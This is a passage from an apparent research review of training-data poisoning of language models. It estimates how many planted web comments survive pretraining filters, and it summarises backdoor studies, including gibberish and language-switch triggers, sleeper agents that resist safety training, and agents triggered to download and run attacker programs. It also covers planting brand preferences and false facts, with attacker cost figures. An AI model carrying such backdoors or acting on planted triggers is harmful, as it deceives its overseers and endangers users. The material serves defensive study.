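Graf and colleagues consider this many attempts feasible for software that posts comments automatically. But the 3.4% includes every page on which they detected comments, even pages that require an account. In another scan of the same crawl, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that anyone could use. If the attacker used only pages with such a form, and those pages passed the filters at the same rate, the attack would still need about 6,300 comments, but the attacker would have to search roughly 820,000 pages to find enough places to post.

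The researchers did not measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would stop. Many website owners check comments before publishing them, and the stored copy of a page doesn't show whether they do. If websites rejected nine comments out of ten, the attacker would need to submit 63,000. The same text on thousands of pages would also be an obvious target for a spam filter that covers many websites.

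Wikipedia would require fewer attempts. At a success rate of 6.5%, about 3,800 well-timed edits would put 250 altered articles into a snapshot. But those edits would all be on one closely watched site, whose editors could notice the pattern and ban the accounts. Comments would be spread across thousands of websites whose owners have no reason to share information about them.

Graf and colleagues make the attack sound larger than it is by comparing it with Wikipedia. They point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents available for the Olmo 3 corpus. But the 0.13% is a success rate, so an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to affect that share of it. With 190,000 attempts, the attacker would reach 250 documents, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied more than four million documents to the final Olmo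 3 corpus.

A page with a planted comment also contains much less planted text than a document written entirely by an attacker. At 37.5 words each, 250 comments come to about 9,400 words. A later section covers Graf and colleagues' separate test of whether such comments change a model's preferences.

### Why the filters do little to stop planted comments

Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant. Even if it is real, pages with planted comments still passed about three-quarters as often as pages with their original ones.

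The filters remove most planted comments only because they remove most pages. They evaluate each page as a whole, so a comment of a few dozen words has little effect on whether a long article passes. When the researchers had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using the pipeline's results as feedback, the survival rate did not rise significantly.

Removing duplicate documents had no effect on whether planted comments survived. The software compares whole pages, so it keeps two different articles even if the same comment appears under both. Olmo 3's developers also removed repeated passages within pages, but Ettinger and colleagues report that this step looked for passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. The average comment in the experiment was less than half that long.

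The software that curates a pretraining corpus usually has no record of who wrote each part of a page or when, whereas a search engine has a log of its queries.

### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues tested advertisements that advertising networks place automatically and found that none of the advertisers' text appeared in the extracted text. Such advertisements might otherwise be an easier way to plant text, since anyone can pay to put words on thousands of websites.

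Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the programs inside it. When a person opens the page in a browser, one of those programs contacts an advertising network, which holds an auction and fills the advertising slot. In the saved copy, the slot is still empty. The researchers examined more than a million slots on 330,567 pages and found that 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

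Some crawlers run a page's programs, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with a browser that runs them too. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them displayed the advertisement in a frame from another website. Browsers keep such a frame's contents separate from the surrounding page, so the advertisement's words did not appear in the page's text. Another 5.6% of the slots contained text, but only topic links generated by Google and stray computer code.

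The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or advertisements that a website's owner sells and places directly. Those can be part of the page's own text, but an attacker would have to arrange them with each website separately.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers use a language model to rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. To test whether this removes poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, a paragraph at a time, in the style of Wikipedia.

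| Planted text | Pages | What the researchers looked for | Survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random characters after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 310 | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | Trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than a rival | 300 | Claim | 65.3% |

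When a model is asked to rewrite a page in good prose, it will usually keep a fluent claim because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, but a trigger made of random characters has no meaning to preserve. The harmful answers survived on 70% of the pages, but usually without the trigger. A model trained on pages without the trigger might still learn something harmful, but it could not learn to connect the trigger with the answer.

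Rewriting would therefore hinder some attacks far more than others. If a developer rewrote every page and discarded the originals, an attacker would have to try about 285,000 pages instead of 190,000 to get 250 planted claims into the corpus, and about 2.8 million to get in 250 harmful answers with their triggers intact. A developer who also trained on the original pages would lose this protection.

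### Planted pages found in a real corpus

Some website owners who oppose AI run crawler tarpits, programs that trap AI crawlers in an endless supply of machine-generated pages. Others use Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and computer code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of these tools into Common Crawl and one published corpus, which let them study real pages instead of simulated ones.

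They checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving planted material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of them, and 495 of these came from a tarpit called Nepenthes. Common Crawl stored no planted material from the other five. The reasons included a block on AI crawlers and a page whose text appeared only when a browser ran its scripts.

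The researchers then looked for Nepenthes pages in FineWeb, a large public corpus built from Common Crawl. They searched the parts of FineWeb that came from two crawls in 2025. Those crawls had captured 36 of the tarpit's pages, and one of them was in FineWeb. It contained nonsense about the Red Sox and the population of Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. Its timestamp in FineWeb matched the one on Common Crawl's copy to the second.

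When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran stored Nepenthes pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3% survived, which predicts about one page out of 36. One page did get through, which is too few to test the prediction closely but shows that planted text has reached a corpus that developers can download. This case doesn't test the first term in the formula for comments, because the people who ran the tarpit controlled the website and didn't need anyone's permission to post.

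### How much depends on the pipeline

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also reconstructed the filters behind two other public corpora, C4 and DCLM-baseline, and found that the same text could survive well in one pipeline and be almost entirely filtered out in another.

| Source of text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM-baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poison Fountain | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
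| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed C4 and FineWeb more often than ordinary pages did, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. None of the pipelines removed it for being wrong. Most rejections came from a rule about the proportion of words that contain letters, which removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

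The results for code were similar. Three researchers checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found mistakes in 66.5% of it. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the filters for a public code corpus, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. In another test, with poisoned examples from three earlier studies, the survival rates of poisoned documents and their clean originals never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

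Graf and colleagues used only the Olmo 3 pipeline, so their 0.13% could be far off for another corpus. If pages with comments passed the filters as often as the ordinary pages in the table, an attacker would have to try about 67,000 pages to get 250 comments into a corpus filtered like C4, and about five million for one filtered like DCLM-baseline.

A developer can also remove comments before filtering. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes doing this for a collection of text from German academic websites, using a single setting in the extraction program. This would bring the second term in the formula close to zero wherever the program recognised the comments correctly, but it would also remove genuine discussions.

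Commercial developers may not start from the same pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a web collection of 245 billion pages drawn from outside suppliers and a selected part of Common Crawl, with different filters for different kinds of website. The largest AI companies also run their own crawlers, which may visit different websites than Common Crawl does, return more often or run the scripts on a page. These companies don't publish what they collect, so outsiders, including attackers, can't calculate the inclusion probability for their models.

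## How many documents install a hidden trigger

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could install a simple backdoor in language models of very different sizes. The largest model trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not protect it. Most earlier researchers had measured poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models look harder to attack than small ones.

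### Earlier backdoor experiments

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so most early experiments poisoned small models or the later stages of training. Wallace and colleagues (2021) used hard-to-spot poisoned examples to plant triggers that changed a model's predictions. Wan and colleagues (2023) attacked instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. With as few as 100 poisoned examples, they made the T5 model treat words and phrases of their choice as negative. Bowen and colleagues (2024) found that poisoning affected larger models more than smaller ones.

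Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training often reported only the poison rate and did not vary the mix of clean and poisoned data. If 100 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000 install a backdoor, the attacker may have needed either 100 examples or 1% of the set. Finding out which requires another test with a larger set.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, moved the attack to pretraining and usually poisoned 0.1% of the corpus. But they trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so that rate always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. Their comparison of model sizes therefore also couldn't separate the effect of the amount of poisoned data from the effect of its share of the corpus.

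### Training 72 models

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and three other institutions, used more training text for larger models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) on 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found to be roughly the best ratio for a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They tried each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated each test with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

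The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers drew these tokens from the vocabulary of a different tokenizer, so the models probably split them into more, smaller tokens. That would explain why the average document was 1,680 tokens long. At that length, 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens.

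To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 excerpts of ordinary text to continue, with and without the trigger at the end. They measured the perplexity of what the model wrote, which is high for gibberish because random text is hard to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they saw the writing clearly decline.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250 or 500. Models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The table shows the results for 250 documents and the standard amount of training text. The last column comes from Anthropic's description of the study's charts.

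| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Rise in perplexity late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 400–500 |

The backdoor was weakest in the smallest model, which had the highest poison rate. If clean text had diluted the poison, the backdoor should have been weakest in the largest model.

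The backdoor appeared quite suddenly during training. In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, the output after the trigger began to degrade once the model had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the 600-million model, this took about 150 to 250. When the researchers halved or doubled the corpus for the two smaller models, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. The minimum for the larger models may therefore be well below 250, the smaller of the two numbers that worked.

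### Switching from English to German

Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues also tried to make a model switch from English to German, which requires it to keep writing coherently. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers have published copies saved at many points during training, so the researchers could resume training from one instead of starting from scratch.

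The trigger was three Latin-sounding words. In each poisoned example, a German translation replaced the 300 tokens that followed the trigger. The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often.

They also poisoned copies of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end. In each case, four batches of only poisoned examples were enough for a high success rate, regardless of how much clean text the model had already been trained on.

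Those four batches contained about 4,100 examples, more than 16 times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish. German may be harder to teach, but packing the examples together also seems to make them less effective, since the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers put more into each batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned text, however many poisoned examples each update includes. They leave testing this to others.

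The suggestion would help explain the results for gibberish, where the researchers scattered the documents at random. If a developer split a 260-billion-token corpus into batches of 4 million tokens, training would take 65,000 steps, and nearly all of the 250 documents would fall in different steps. Doubling the corpus would double the number of steps, but only about 250 of them would still contain a poisoned document.

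The German backdoor's success rate fell slowly when the researchers continued training for at least 1,700 steps without any poisoned examples. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples earlier, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes a backdoor last longest.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the four or five fully poisoned batches, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes produced German too. This soon became rare during clean training, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have been less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

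### Poisoning a finished model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German backdoor. The model switched languages more than 80% of the time once the set included between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, in which $n$ is the size of the whole set and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples:

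$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

To keep the success rate the same in a larger set, an attacker has to keep $0.9^k \ln(n/2)$ the same. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 therefore requires

$$\frac{\ln\left(\ln 50{,}000 \,/\, \ln 500\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)} \approx 5$$

more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the exact figure means little. It does show how weakly the result depended on clean data.

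Lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, protected the model far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data. When the researchers cut the rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, repeated the comparison with a harder behaviour. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that uses software tools to take an extra, harmful action when a trigger appeared. They counted the backdoor as installed if the action followed the trigger at least 90% of the time. In 161 runs, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed the backdoor, even when they made up almost half of the data. Successful installation became common only with about 1,000 or more.

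This supports the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, but it is a narrower test of dilution because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

### Why a count could matter more than a share

A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, SUDO in angle brackets, so very little of it trains the model to continue normally after the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

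Some simple arithmetic shows how it would work. Suppose that each poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and the gibberish by an amount $g$, each clean document weakens it by $d$, and the backdoor works once the link reaches a strength $S$. With $k$ poisoned documents and $N$ clean ones, the attacker needs

$$kg - Nd \ge S, \quad\text{or}\quad k \ge \frac{S + Nd}{g}.$$

If $d$ is close to zero, the attacker needs about $S/g$ documents however large the corpus is. If $d$ is larger, the number needed grows with the corpus, so the attacker has to control a share of it. In the first section's examples, $d$ is close to zero for "copper lantern nine" and large for "the capital of France is". The poison rate also matters for more general damage. For instance, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model gets worse at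 predicting ordinary text as the rate rises.

The German backdoor declined slowly during clean training, which shows that $d$ is not exactly zero even for a rare trigger. Learning about other subjects can gradually disturb the link. Poisoned documents were on average about a billion tokens of clean text apart in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, compared with about 48 million in the smallest model's. The backdoor still worked, so the larger model either forgot very little between poisoned documents or learned more from each one.

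The main experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of corpus size, because the larger models were also trained on larger corpora. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model's greater size may offset some of the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs on half and twice the usual amount of text kept model size fixed, but they covered only a fourfold range of corpus sizes. If large models do learn more from each poisoned document, a small model trained on an enormous corpus might resist the attack better than these results suggest.

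Clean examples can even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a small set of poisoned examples didn't install a backdoor by itself, but did so reliably when combined with clean examples of the same task in the same format. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model has no evidence that the behaviour depends on the trigger rather than the task. The clean examples provide that evidence by showing the same task without the trigger or the behaviour.

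Pallakonda and colleagues saw a related effect. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 almost never misbehaved without the trigger. When most of the examples were poisoned, the same was true of only 7 of 27 models, and a developer could easily have noticed the misbehavior in the other 20.

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. They calculated how strong a trigger must be, meaning how much it must change the input, for an attack to succeed when a fraction $\pi$ of the training data is poisoned. If the neuron can only use features fixed before training, the required strength is proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$, so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature that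 detects the trigger, the required strength is proportional to $\pi^{-1/4}$, and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong.

Language models learn their own features, so the theory gives a reason to expect that clean data only weakly dilutes the poison. But it doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, because a lower poison rate still requires a stronger trigger. The theory also describes a single neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, which is much simpler than a model that writes text.

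### What survives post-training

The public mostly uses models that have been through post-training, which might remove a backdoor planted earlier. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this with models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned the pretraining data, then trained the models on examples of good responses and on pairs of better and worse answers. The results depended on the backdoor's purpose.

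The attack that survived best made models write gibberish when a prompt included the trigger. Some of the poisoned models did so every time, but behaved like clean models without the trigger. The attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but had no clear effect at 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed to produce gibberish and 250 (420,000 tokens) worked, so their threshold falls within that range. The two teams used different documents and tested at different stages, so the agreement is only rough.

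Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. This backdoor also survived. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a carefully written request extracted from a clean model.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the model's answers, often into incoherent text, but they saw no consistent increase in unsafe answers. They suggest their models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complicated pattern.

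In a small test on the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples in which the user asked a question in German and the model answered in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

The test favoured the developer because the examples taught the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Ordinary safety training does the same for harmful requests, since it includes many examples of refusals, but it is less likely to include examples that discourage gibberish after an odd phrase. That may be why the gibberish backdoor survived and the one for harmful requests did not.

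Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, found backdoors that were harder to remove. They trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the behaviour could withstand further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond to them properly. The behaviour was most persistent in the larger models.

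Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Their work shows that a well-established backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't show that a few hundred web pages could establish one that firmly.

### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and tracked it through full post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then turned each into an agent that does tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker. The trigger was a rare string of characters in one version and any file path containing a certain company's name in the other. The second version could therefore activate during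 ordinary work at that company.

They first poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, using about 500,000 documents. After post-training, they gave the 4-billion-parameter agent 32 attempts at each prompt. When the trigger was a file path, the agent produced the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of prompts, and in about half of all attempts. When the trigger was the rare string, it did so at least once for 10.5% of prompts, and in 1.8% of all attempts.

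The content of the documents mattered as much as their number. Those results came from documents that described the planted rule in ordinary prose. When the researchers used the same quantity of invented conversations instead, the file-path trigger worked for only 3.2% of prompts.

They then tried smaller numbers of documents. The table gives the results for the rare string, again as the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

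| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The researchers also tried 250 documents with the file-path trigger, which had no effect on any of the three models. But these documents averaged about 200 tokens, so together they contained about 50,000, an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The row for 2,500 documents, with about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison, and there the backdoor barely worked. Training a model to produce this behaviour evidently takes much more poisoned text than training it to produce gibberish, at least when the model is tested after post-training.

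It is less clear whether the count still matters more than the share. With 50,000 poisoned documents in each corpus, the backdoor was far more successful in the middle-sized model than in the other two, a pattern that neither the count nor the share explains. But each figure in the table comes from a single run, and chance made a big difference. When Hu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the rare string's success rate ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

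The tests at 0.1% give some information about the effect of model size, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text and the same number of poisoned documents. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Larger models seem to learn more from the same poison, as Bowen and colleagues also found. This pattern may be limited to backdoors, since Graf and colleagues found that when a planted preference had no trigger, post-training removed more of it from larger models.

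### Larger models and shorter documents

Souly and colleagues caution that they tested only simple behaviours, trained no model with more than 13 billion parameters and did not put their models through realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern will continue in larger models.

The Olmo 3 corpus has about 23 times as many tokens as the largest corpus in the experiment. The results so far show no sign that the pattern stops holding, but a model could forget the trigger too slowly for anyone to notice over 260 billion tokens and still forget enough to matter over several trillion.

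The experiment also leaves open whether an attacker needs 250 documents or 420,000 tokens, because the researchers did not test shorter documents. Short documents might work as well as long ones if success depends on the number of weight updates, but not if it depends on how much gibberish the model sees. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted were so short that 250 of them would contain only about 12,000 tokens, or 3% of the amount that worked here. The previous section's estimate of how many pages an attacker would have to try assumes that such comments work as well as full documents, which nobody has tested for this backdoor.

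## How many documents shift a belief, a preference or general quality

Almost nobody but the attacker writes a backdoor's trigger, so little other training text competes with the attacker's documents. Changing how a model answers ordinary questions about a car maker, a vaccine or a bushfire is harder, because other people have written about those subjects too.

### Competing with other text on the subject

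Suppose Quillmere, the fictional plumbing firm, plants 1,000 sentences that call it the best plumber in Eastmarch. The rest of a 100-billion-token corpus contains 200 sentences that recommend other Eastmarch plumbers, so the planted text makes up 83% of the recommendations. A corpus ten times as large, collected in the same way, would contain about 2,000 rival recommendations, and Quillmere's share would fall to 33%.

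If an attacker plants $k$ statements among $N$ tokens of ordinary text, and that text contains an average of $r$ rival statements per token, the planted share of all statements on the subject is

$$\frac{k}{k + rN}.$$

The poison count matters most when $rN$ is much smaller than $k$, as with a rare trigger, and the poison rate matters instead when $rN$ is much larger than $k$, as with the capital of France. For a small firm that few people write about, $rN$ may never get that large, so what a model says about the firm would be easy to manipulate, like the autocomplete suggestions for a rare search phrase.

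### Preferences between rival brands

After estimating how many planted comments reach a corpus, Graf and colleagues tested what such comments do to a model. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort. In one passage, the question is which planes pilots prefer to fly, and the answer is Boeing's, because of the cockpit design.

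The researchers planted 40 of the 60 passages and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, with planted text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They scored each model by how often it gave a test answer a higher probability than the same answer with the two names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the planted brand about half the time, and the clean models did so 52–55% of the time.

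They then instruction-tuned the models on chat and safety examples that contained no planted text. The table shows how many percentage points higher the models scored than clean models of the same size, before and after this tuning.

| Parameters | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0, then +1.8 | +9.5, then +5.5 | +18.6, then +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7, then +3.1 | +16.0, then +5.3 | +20.1, then +5.6 |
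| 260 million | +6.5, then +4.2 | +15.1, then +2.9 | +19.6, then +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1, then +1.5 | +17.6, then +2.7 | +20.7, then +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2, then +2.3 | +18.7, then +3.3 | +19.0, then +2.6 |

Planting one token in every 100,000 shifted the largest model's preferences by 11.2 points, but only 2.3 points remained after instruction tuning. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model retained about 40% of its shift after tuning, and the two largest retained less than 15%.

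It is hard to tell whether the poisoning had a real effect on the two largest models. Each score rests on 20 test answers per pair of brands, so a difference of two or three points could be noise. The measured effect also did not grow with the poison rate. In the 709-million-parameter model, it went from +1.5 to +2.7 and then down to +0.9 as the rate rose a hundredfold.

Chatbot models are far larger than these and go through much more post-training. If the trend continued, a planted preference of this kind would be almost invisible in a finished product. But a company that adapted the pretrained model in its own way might still inherit the full effect.

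### The same results as counts

The larger models trained on more text, so the same poison rate meant more planted text. At 40 tokens per parameter, a rate of 0.001% is 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Graf and colleagues reported their results by rate, but converting the rates to token counts makes it possible to compare models that received similar amounts of planted text at very different rates.

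| Planted tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift before tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | +16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 |
| 2.84 million | 709 million | 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 |

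The first two rows differ tenfold in poison rate but have almost the same count, and their shifts are within two points. The smallest model at 0.1% and the largest at 0.01% also had nearly identical shifts. The shifts at 520,000 and 600,000 tokens match less closely. Even so, the count predicts these results much better than the rate does, since models with the same rate of 0.001% had shifts from +3.0 to +11.2. More planted text made little difference above about 2.6 million tokens.

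The count therefore seems to matter for preferences as well as for backdoors, at least in corpora of 2.6 to 52 billion tokens. Many web pages mention both Citroen and Renault, but far fewer compare their comfort on rough roads. If rival text was that scarce, $rN$ would have stayed small throughout the experiment, and a much larger corpus could still dilute the planted passages. As in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, a larger model may also learn more from each passage, which would hide some dilution.

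Repetition is another limitation. A planted comment averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so a full set of 40 comes to roughly 2,000 tokens. The smallest dose repeated each comment about 13 times and the largest about 26,000 times. The ceiling of about 20 points may come from having only 40 distinct comments to learn from, and more varied text might have raised it.

If each comment is 50 tokens long, 26,000 tokens is about 520 comments. At Graf and colleagues' survival rates, an attacker would have to post about 25 comments for every one that reached the corpus, or 13,000 to move the smallest model by three points. Moving a model by about ten points would take around 130,000 comments, and getting close to the ceiling would take 1.3 million. These estimates hold only if a comment under an unrelated article affects the model as much as a planted passage did. Even then, instruction tuning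 would undo most of the effect in a large model.

### Does the planted text have to look like a chat?

In the main experiment, the planted passages contained the labels "User" and "Assistant", which a developer could easily search for. Graf and colleagues repeated the 0.1% runs with the plainer labels "Q" and "A", and again with no labels.

| Labels | Shift before tuning, all five sizes | After tuning, 65 million | After tuning, 1.3 billion |
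| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User and Assistant | +18.6 to +20.7 | +7.4 | +2.6 |
| Q and A | +17.9 to +19.5 | +8.1 | +2.2 |
| None | +17.4 to +19.6 | +9.0 | −0.3 |

The labels made hardly any difference before instruction tuning, so a filter that looks for chat transcripts would not remove the problem. But the researchers tested each pretrained model in the format of its own planted text, so the results don't show that unlabelled passages would change a pretrained model's answers to labelled questions. After tuning, every model answered in the same chat format, and the unlabelled passages had no measurable effect on the largest model.

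### Implanting a false fact

Safety researchers sometimes deliberately give a model a false belief, for example to see how it behaves under the belief that nobody is testing it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how much text this takes. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, then trained Meta's Llama 3.3, a finished model with 70 billion parameters, on those documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

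The 24 claims ranged from plausible events to obvious nonsense, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Another was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The model's answers typically began to match the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they did so consistently for the more plausible claims when the researchers asked about them directly. More documents continued to strengthen the effect for the obviously false claims.

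With the full 40,000 documents, the model did more than repeat the false claims. They also affected its responses when researchers tested it indirectly, for instance by requesting code for a smart oven. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles only slightly reduced its support for the claims.

The apparent credibility of the documents hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues replaced the people and institutions in them with famous or invented ones, or removed them altogether, and the model learned the claims about equally well. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly helped much more.

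When the researchers repeated a smaller set of documents to keep the amount of training the same, the model learned the plausible claims just as well. For one implausible claim, however, cutting the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced the model's agreement from 80% to 50%. These results give some reason to think that Graf and colleagues' repeated passages were a fair test of a simple preference, though perhaps not of an implausible claim.

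These counts may not apply to pretraining. The planted documents made up half of the text in a final round of training, so no later training weakened their effect. In a pretraining corpus, the same documents would be scattered among billions of others. Slocum and colleagues did not test whether adding more ordinary text would raise the number of planted documents needed.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used 10,000 documents for each false fact in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* when they needed reliable examples of the method. Their models, with about 8 billion parameters, did as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics but became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones.

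In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about 40 false facts, with each document's fact stated in the prompt. They then put 80 new false facts in the prompt. Without this training, the model treated the new fact as its own knowledge in 8% of answers. The rate was 21% after training on one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Training on false documents made the model more likely to accept other falsehoods from its prompt. The experiment did not measure how many documents it takes to implant a fact permanently.

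### A thousand short sentences

A much smaller amount of text can change the answer to a simple question. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained existing models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 such sentences per country, eight models with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests. After 500, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

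If every sentence were as short as the example, 1,000 of them would total about 6,000 words, a tiny fraction of the text that Slocum and colleagues needed. But the tests were very different. Tian and Rizoiu's direct test compared the probabilities of two city names at the end of a short factual sentence, much like those in training, while Slocum and colleagues asked open questions and judged the whole answer.

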